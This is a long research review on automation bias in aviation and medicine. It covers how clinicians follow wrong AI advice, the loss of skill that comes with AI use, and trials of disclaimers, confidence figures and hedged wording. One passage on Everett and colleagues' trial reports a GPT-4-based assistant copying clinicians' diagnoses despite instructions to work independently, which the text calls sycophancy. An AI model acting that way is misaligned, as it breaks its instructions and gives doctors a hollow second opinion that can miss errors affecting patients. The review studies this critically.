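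In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alerted airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had limited ability to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and lacked an adequate process for assessing their manual flying and their monitoring of automation. In 2022 the FAA issued fuller guidance, again asking airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand.

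Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study led by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, which suggests that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on did worse on these mental tasks.

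The study didn't follow pilots over time, so it can't prove that automation caused the weakness. But it suggests that practice should include the reasoning as well as the physical task. A doctor who types out prescriptions herself after an assistant has checked them is practising very little. She would learn more by working out drug interactions before reading the assistant's answer. She could do this with routine prescriptions, where the assistant will catch a mistake, just as a pilot can choose a clear day to fly by hand. Airlines can schedule such practice and regulators can ask for it, but nobody schedules it or asks for it for a patient at home.

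### From the cockpit to the chat window

Pilots train for years and take regular simulator tests, yet many still followed a false warning that they knew how to check. Professional knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to protect a doctor. A patient knows less but sometimes has more time. If divided attention is a main cause of these errors, a patient at home with one question may be better able to check an answer than a pilot landing in ice or a doctor with a full waiting room. But she is less able to check it if she doesn't know where to look. Skitka's students had gauges in front of them that were always right, whereas she has to find a reliable source herself, such as a pharmacist.

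The cockpit aids were also narrow. "Right 70% of the time" was a clear description of an aid that only diagnosed icing, and researchers could test such an aid thoroughly. An assistant may discuss warfarin, a tax return and a broken boiler in the same hour, and a single accuracy figure for all three would be of little use for any of them.

The biggest difference is probably how soon people find out they were wrong. An aircraft responds to its controls within seconds, so McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could try one response, see that it wasn't working and reverse it. If the patient takes clarithromycin with warfarin, she may feel well for days while her risk of bleeding rises. She needs to hear the assistant's doubts before she takes the first tablet. She also needs to know which signs would show that the plan is going wrong, such as unusual bruising or a high blood-test result, and whom to call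 if they appear.

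## Trials and experiments with clinicians

A radiologist who misreads a mammogram may not find out for a year or more, so she has to catch an AI's mistakes by reading the image herself. Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch such mistakes, using either errors planted in the advice or errors the AI actually made.

### Planted errors in mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

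| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many mammograms right as the inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. The inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger. In a real clinic, that would mean calling back more healthy women for tests.

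Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the fall from 80% to 20% shows the difference between getting right and wrong advice. The experiment didn't test radiologists without advice, and some of the 80% was probably due to the right suggestions.

The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, someone who knows nothing about a system and sees it get ten out of ten right should expect it to be right next time with a probability of

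$$\frac{10+1}{10+2} \approx 92\%$$

After that, it was right only 70% of the time.

These radiologists made commission errors, since they followed a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. When the AI failed to mark cancers, the share that a typical radiologist found fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so their knowledge of what a tumour looks like helped them less.

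Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that three measures could help: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Making users feel accountable may be hard, since telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference in Mosier and colleagues' study.

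### Doctors trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of language models would still follow the models' mistakes. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, but for the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into those for three of the six cases.

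About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors. Physicians who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases they affected.

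The course may still have helped, but every physician had taken it, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. Skitka's training reduced commission errors by about a third, and a course with a similar effect would still leave many. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Showing doctors why an AI reached its answer may not solve the problem either. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations (summarised in Bokov, Panin and colleagues, *AI CONSILIUM*, 2026).

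### Citations as a reason to believe

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, which doctors can check when they doubt an answer. In their study, 46 physicians answered each question alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected about two-thirds of their fixable errors. Overall, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

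What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations, as Chanda and colleagues found.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues call the drop from 92% to 35% a key safety risk. But the citations also helped indicate whether CORA was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they thought none did. In disagreements where a citation seemed supportive, physicians corrected 93 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Ignoring the citations would have prevented most of those 15 errors but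 also many of the 93 corrections.

The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already half believed CORA's answer may have read its citations more generously, in which case the citations weren't the only reason she switched.

The physicians lost more through under-reliance on CORA than through the "false reliance" in the study's title. By the published counts, CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time, five points more than the physicians' answers with its help. The physicians stayed wrong in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA in 17. In the other six cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one, CORA had agreed with their first answer. These counts weight all errors equally, though errors in medicine are rarely equally bad.

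### Learning from patients who recover

Doctors could also learn that an AI is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

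Patients' chances of recovery did not depend on their labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
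| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices helped mislead them. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who looked only at who recovered would have thought the labels were right. To find the mistake, she had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In the second experiment, the physicians still believed the labels, and they also thought a useless drug worked. Both groups recovered equally often, so a difference in recovery rates can't explain their belief in the labels.

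The physicians knew nothing about the disease except the labels and the outcomes, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues admit that following the AI at first may have been sensible, and note that medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These points justify the early decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

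Physicians who thought the AI was reliable followed the labels no more than those who didn't, so an assistant that described itself more modestly might have changed little here. Telling the physicians to compare treated and untreated patients within each group would probably have helped more.

### Good advice that doctors don't use

Like Chanda and colleagues' physicians, those in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did worse than the AI that was helping them. The trial randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary references such as Google. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

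*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) notes that the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. After adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored two points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from four points lower to eight points higher. Even an eight-point gain would be well short of GPT-4's lead.

The trial doesn't show how often the physicians received good advice from GPT-4, so we can't conclude that they ignored it. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt in advance and gave GPT-4 each case in full, whereas 16 of the 25 physicians with access to it had used it rarely, only once or never before the trial. Some may have asked it narrow questions and received narrow answers. The researchers also gave points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis. A model can write such lists quickly and completely, while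 a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave out things she knows.

*Calibrated Reliance* describes another trial, in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients. With GPT-4, they scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. So doctors can benefit from a language model, and the result of one diagnostic trial doesn't apply to everything they do. According to Bokov and colleagues, two 2026 meta-analyses found that clinicians with a language model did better than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the size of the benefit varied a lot and many of the studies may have been biased.

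Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with what they see. As *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises their results, AI predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, and the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings.

The second mistake matters most when the radiologist and the AI agree. Suppose that before looking at a chest X-ray, she thinks pneumonia is as likely as not. After looking, she puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and so does the AI. If the two had separate evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance. But if both are relying on the same faint shadow, the AI's answer adds no evidence and the chance is still 80%. So a radiologist can give the AI's answer too little weight when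 it differs from hers and too much when it matches. An assistant could reduce this overconfidence in matching answers by showing her what its answer is based on.

### Whether the AI should speak first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem Goh and colleagues had found. They used the same kinds of cases and the same scoring, but wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. One group of clinicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other wrote theirs first, gave it to the AI with the case, and could then revise it.

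| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Clinicians did clearly better with either order than without AI. The difference between the two orders was too small to be sure of, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that affect patients most, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than the others.

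Everett and colleagues suspect that clinicians stuck too closely to the AI's answers when they saw them first, but found clearer signs that the AI stuck to the clinicians' answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had answered first. This happened even though its instructions told it to work independently. This is sycophancy, or something very close to it, and it makes a second opinion less useful because the AI is less likely to suggest what the doctor has missed.

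A doctor can avoid both problems by writing down her own view and then asking the AI about the case in a new chat, without telling it what she thinks. The family doctor who plans to prescribe clarithromycin with an extra blood test should ask "Which antibiotic would you choose for this patient, and why?" before she asks "Is my plan all right?" She can then compare its plan with her own.

The AI also made some answers worse. When clinicians revised their first answers, their scores on diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues didn't establish whether any of the 12 changes would have harmed a patient, which matters more than how many there were.

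### What planted and natural errors can show

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice can decide which advice is wrong, make sure there are enough wrong answers to study, and measure how much wrong advice changes a doctor's decision. This method can't show whether the AI does more good than harm in practice, because the researchers chose its error rate.

Suppose an AI raises doctors' accuracy by ten points when it is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong. If *e* is the share of cases in which it is wrong, the overall change in points is

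$$10(1-e) - 30e$$

The doctors would lose ten points at the 50% error rate that Qazi and colleagues created, lose two at the 30% rate in Dratsch and colleagues' last 40 mammograms, and gain eight at a 5% rate. They are equally likely to follow the AI when it is wrong in all three cases, but it harms them overall only if it is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

This calculation assumes that doctors check advice equally carefully however often it is wrong. They probably don't, since people who rarely see a machine fail tend to stop checking it. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice but understate how likely a doctor is to follow any one wrong answer.

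Natural errors give a truer picture of the overall effect, but they make it harder to tell why a doctor was wrong, because an AI tends to fail on difficult cases, where doctors also fail without help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a good way to separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the case. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some consultations.

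When the AI was wrong, the doctors' main diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. So about two-thirds of the matches that look like over-reliance would have happened without any advice. The study was small, so the remaining 17 points could be due to chance. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI's help and 62.3% without it.

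The doctors without AI couldn't look anything up, so the benefit over normal practice may be smaller. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The same difficulty affects a larger study of natural errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without unedited advice from GPT-4. Those given advice saw a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, while those who saw a list gained only 2.5 points, which could be chance. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other two formats.

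In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning may have done better mainly because they received better advice. The reasoning format made GPT-4 more accurate, with 80% of diagnoses right instead of 75%. On cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors notice errors, but their figures don't support this very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI about equally often with the detailed reasoning (30.4%) and with a single diagnosis (30.6%).

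The high figures for the list are also uncertain. GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format, so some of the radiologists who "followed" a wrong diagnosis on the list may have reached it on their own. Researchers could find out how many by showing the same cases to radiologists in the control group and counting how often they gave the AI's wrong answer.

### AI in everyday practice

The largest trial with real patients found a clear benefit. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard method or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones a radiologist missed. *Augmentation or erosion?*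 (Sánchez, 2026) gives the results.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial gives good evidence that AI support didn't increase these cancers by much. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

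This result is consistent with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues. Some Swedish radiologists may well have followed the AI when it was wrong, but it helped them often enough to outweigh the harm. The trial supports the claim that radiologists using this system find more cancers than two radiologists without it, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist should trust the system when it disagrees with her.

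Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied such disagreements in ordinary hospital work. They followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking.

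The follow-up scans are inconclusive. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't reported, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist agreed 54% of the time that the second scan showed no clot. The first radiologist may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted almost all of them, so they probably weren't all using it well.

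In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that doctors copy an AI's judgments. At two Chinese hospitals, a chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report with suggested diagnoses and tests for the specialist they were about to see. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations after a chatbot interview were 28.7% shorter (3.1 minutes instead of 4.4).

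The researchers then tested whether a computer could tell notes that specialists wrote after reading a chatbot report from notes they wrote without one. It did little better than guessing, which Tao and colleagues consider strong evidence against copying. The result is reassuring, but it can't rule out occasional copying, because the notes as a whole would look much the same if specialists adopted a wrong diagnosis from one report in 50. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report, so it had little chance to influence them. A better test would be to check what the specialists did when the report was wrong.

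AI can also save time without making doctors more accurate. *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which Kremer and colleagues gave 82 physicians difficult cases in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. Half could use certified diagnostic software based on a language model, and half could use ordinary search tools. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search tools. Physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others.

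Doctors who reach the same accuracy in less than half the time can see more patients or spend longer with each one, so Yesil Science seems too harsh in calling this a faster way to make confident mistakes. The stronger criticism is that the doctors who used the AI rated its support more highly than the other group rated theirs, though it hadn't made them more accurate. Certification doesn't guarantee that software will make doctors more accurate than a search engine would.

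The trial also suggests some caution about Everett and colleagues' result. The ALLIANCE physicians improved by nearly 12 points when they took a second look with ordinary search tools. Everett and colleagues compared clinicians' revised answers with their first answers, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from thinking about the case again. This is less of a worry for the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first, since they had no earlier answer to revise.

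### Why experience helps only partly

Junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than specialists do, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found the same pattern when radiologists and other doctors used an AI to interpret images. But experience didn't fully protect the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study from wrong AI advice. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' first experiment had an average of 13 years' experience and still believed a meaningless label.

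Part of the reason is that a novice should give the same advice more weight than an expert should. Suppose a radiologist believes that an AI is right nine times out of ten. If there are only two possible ratings, she should overrule the AI only when her own evidence favours the other rating by more than nine to one. A novice rarely has evidence that strong, because she can't distinguish a worrying shadow from a harmless one with much confidence. An expert has it more often, so she rejects wrong advice more often. But some mammograms are unclear to everyone, and for those even an expert should follow an AI that she believes is 90% accurate. If its true accuracy is 70%, she will follow it too often, and her skill at reading mammograms won't help her notice that she has misjudged the AI.

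Experience also doesn't give a doctor more attention or time. The radiologists in the eye-tracking study looked less at cancers that the AI hadn't marked, and knowledge can't make up for that. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Experts can check faster, but an expert with 80 scans to read in a morning may do no more checking than a novice with ten.

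Finally, expertise is narrow. The pharmacologist can probably spot a wrong answer about warfarin at once, because she has seen hundreds of patients who take it. With a new cancer drug she has never used, she is in much the same position as the family doctor. A job title is therefore only a rough guide to how well someone can resist wrong advice. An assistant would learn more by asking how often the user has dealt with the drug.

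### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in two periods, before and after the doctors' clinics began using it routinely. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after.

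The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes could have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a sign that needs confirming and concludes that the research so far doesn't show how large or lasting such effects are.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to point out adenomas and stopped searching the screen as carefully, rather than forgotten how to recognise one. Careful searching could return within days of switching the AI off, while relearning to recognise adenomas might take months of practice. Measuring the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help to show which had happened.

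A loss of skill has to be weighed against what the AI adds while it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 14.4 and 8.8 points. Suppose a doctor's rate rises by one of these amounts when she has the AI and falls by six points when she doesn't. If *s* is the share of her colonoscopies that she performs with AI and *g* is the gain in points, her overall rate goes up when

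$$s > \frac{6}{6+g}$$

She needs the AI in more than 29% of her colonoscopies with the larger gain, and in more than 41% with the smaller gain. A clinic that always runs the AI would therefore still benefit overall, though its patients would be worse off on a day when the system failed. Sánchez adds that one of the trials found the benefit mainly in smaller adenomas, and that neither trial measured how many people later developed cancer, so finding an extra adenoma may matter less than it seems.

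In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue, without data of their own, that automating routine cases would leave doctors with only the hardest ones while their expertise declined. That decline could also weaken doctors' resistance to wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study probably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI, so their results may not predict how well someone who trained with AI throughout will resist its mistakes.

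A clinic could investigate this by switching the AI off for a randomly chosen tenth of routine colonoscopies and tracking each doctor's results. If the AI normally raises the adenoma detection rate by nine to 14 percentage points, the clinic would find adenomas in roughly one fewer patient per 100. It would have to justify those missed adenomas to its patients, but it would learn early if doctors' unaided detection was declining, and the doctors would get regular practice.

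## Experiments on telling people how reliable the AI is

Neither the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions nor the physicians who stuck to wrong answers could tell good advice from bad. An obvious remedy is to tell users how reliable the AI is. Researchers have tested general disclaimers, overall accuracy figures, confidence figures for each answer, hedged wording, and explanations.

Telling people how reliable an AI assistant is can change how much of its advice they follow, or it can help them sort right advice from wrong. Suppose a family doctor disagrees with an assistant on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 80 of them.

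| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) | Her right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 20 | 72 |
| Warning that makes her follow less of everything | 60% | 40% | 20 | 60 |
| Warning that helps her spot errors | 80% | 40% | 40 | 76 |

The gap measures how well she tells the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Both warnings cut over-reliance by the same amount, but the one that leaves the gap unchanged leaves her with 12 fewer right answers. If the assistant had been right on only 20 of the 100 questions, that warning would have given her 12 more. In most of the experiments below, the AI was wrong on more than a third of the questions, which makes caution look more useful than it would be with a better assistant.

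### General disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the advice with GPT-4o's least certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves.

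On the logic questions, half the advice was wrong. These are the results where the advice contradicted someone's first answer:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but also seemed to make them follow right advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, and nothing did so in the task with the jars. When the advice there only implied a number, the share of people who moved towards a helpful estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and towards an unhelpful one from 85% to 57%.

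A disclaimer that is the same on every answer can improve sorting only if it gets people to check. That may explain why the results differed between the tasks, since an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the answer and a photograph of a jar doesn't. The result is also fragile, because it rests on two logic questions per person and was one of many comparisons, with a p-value of 0.04. The session took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer they see all the time.

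Other evidence on disclaimers is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of whether people notice AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no detectable difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment had no detectable effect either.

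Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better for health questions. Five hundred American adults read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 116 saw only the usual one-line warning at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some read about risks specific to health, and some also read about how language models produce such errors.

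The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the others). Explaining how the errors arise had no clear effect on trust or confidence. People who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge were more confident with the cards than with the standard line, while those who did worse lost more trust and were no more confident.

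Zhou and colleagues treat the drop in trust as a correction of over-trust. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether people followed good or bad advice, so trust could have fallen too far. Confidence didn't rise, but that isn't clearly bad, since people who have just learned about several new risks may have good reason to be less sure of themselves. The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions, but had no detectable effect on the preference for AI as a companion.

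General messages about what AI is can also affect how much people rely on its answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 604 people, some of whom watched a short video that presented language models as machines. Those people relied less on answers that contradicted themselves. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only when the error was visible in the text, and a wrong answer about warfarin, for example, can be consistent.

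### An overall accuracy figure

"This system is right 80% of the time" is more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but both are the same for every answer. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that such figures affected people's trust, but so did the accuracy people saw for themselves, which could change the effect of the stated figure.

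Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence to the comparison. Participants made 40 predictions about whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each one, they predicted alone, saw a model's prediction and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The model's stated accuracy, accuracy in use and confidence varied between groups.

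People believed that a more confident model was more likely to be right, but they weren't reliably more willing to follow it. Stated and observed accuracy did affect their willingness, with observed accuracy having the larger effect, but the effects on behaviour were small. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary results, confidence explained about 11% of the variation in what people believed about the model's predictions. Confidence and stated accuracy each explained less than 1% of the variation in how often people followed those predictions.

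Preferring experience to a stated figure is sensible if the experience is long enough. Each phase of this study had only 20 predictions, and a model that is right 70% of the time will usually get anywhere from 10 to 18 of those right. A patient who has asked an assistant three questions about her medicines has learned even less about its reliability, particularly if she never found out whether the answers were right.

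The experiment compared generally confident models with generally unconfident ones, whereas McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw confidence that changed from case to case. So the result also doesn't show that people ignore useful confidence figures.

An accurate figure for an AI's overall reliability can still mislead people when they disagree with it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles with an AI they were told was right about 76% of the time. By the published percentages, the AI was right in 108 of the 206 cases (52%) where it contradicted a student's first answer. Disagreement wasn't the only reason for the lower figure, because the 76% was a rough average for two models and the puzzles were hard. But a student who assumed the AI had a 76% chance of being right in a disagreement would have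 followed it too readily.

### A confidence figure for each answer

Cohen and colleagues also compared confidence figures with explanations. They divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten visual puzzles. One group worked alone. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, either on its own or with an explanation from a language model, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that mattered most, or the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

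Students who saw probabilities corrected 30 of the AI's 80 errors (37.5%), and those who saw language-model explanations corrected 13 of 80 (16.2%). These counts are small, and the differences among the four AI groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The students with probabilities also accepted slightly fewer right answers, so they led by less overall, with 121 right answers out of 200 compared with 114. The explanations and the probabilities came from different AI models, which makes it even harder to attribute the difference to the format.

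Cohen and colleagues gave LSAT questions to another 80 students, again in groups of 20. The AI was again wrong on four questions in ten. Explanations did much better than probabilities.

| LSAT questions | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | All answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
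| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the language model's explanations scored higher than the AI's own 60%, so this was complementarity. Their lead in accuracy over every other group was statistically significant. (The paper gives exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

The probabilities may have failed because they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model, ChatGPT-5, often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy depends on the model and its training.

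Even when the figures are informative, people may not make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the students had kept the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and used their own answer otherwise. They worked out this rule after the experiment, so it may do less well on new puzzles. But the result suggests that an assistant should add advice on what to do with a number, such as "below 70%, check with a pharmacist".

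### Hedges in words

Assistants mostly express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions, and they could also open its sources or look elsewhere. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

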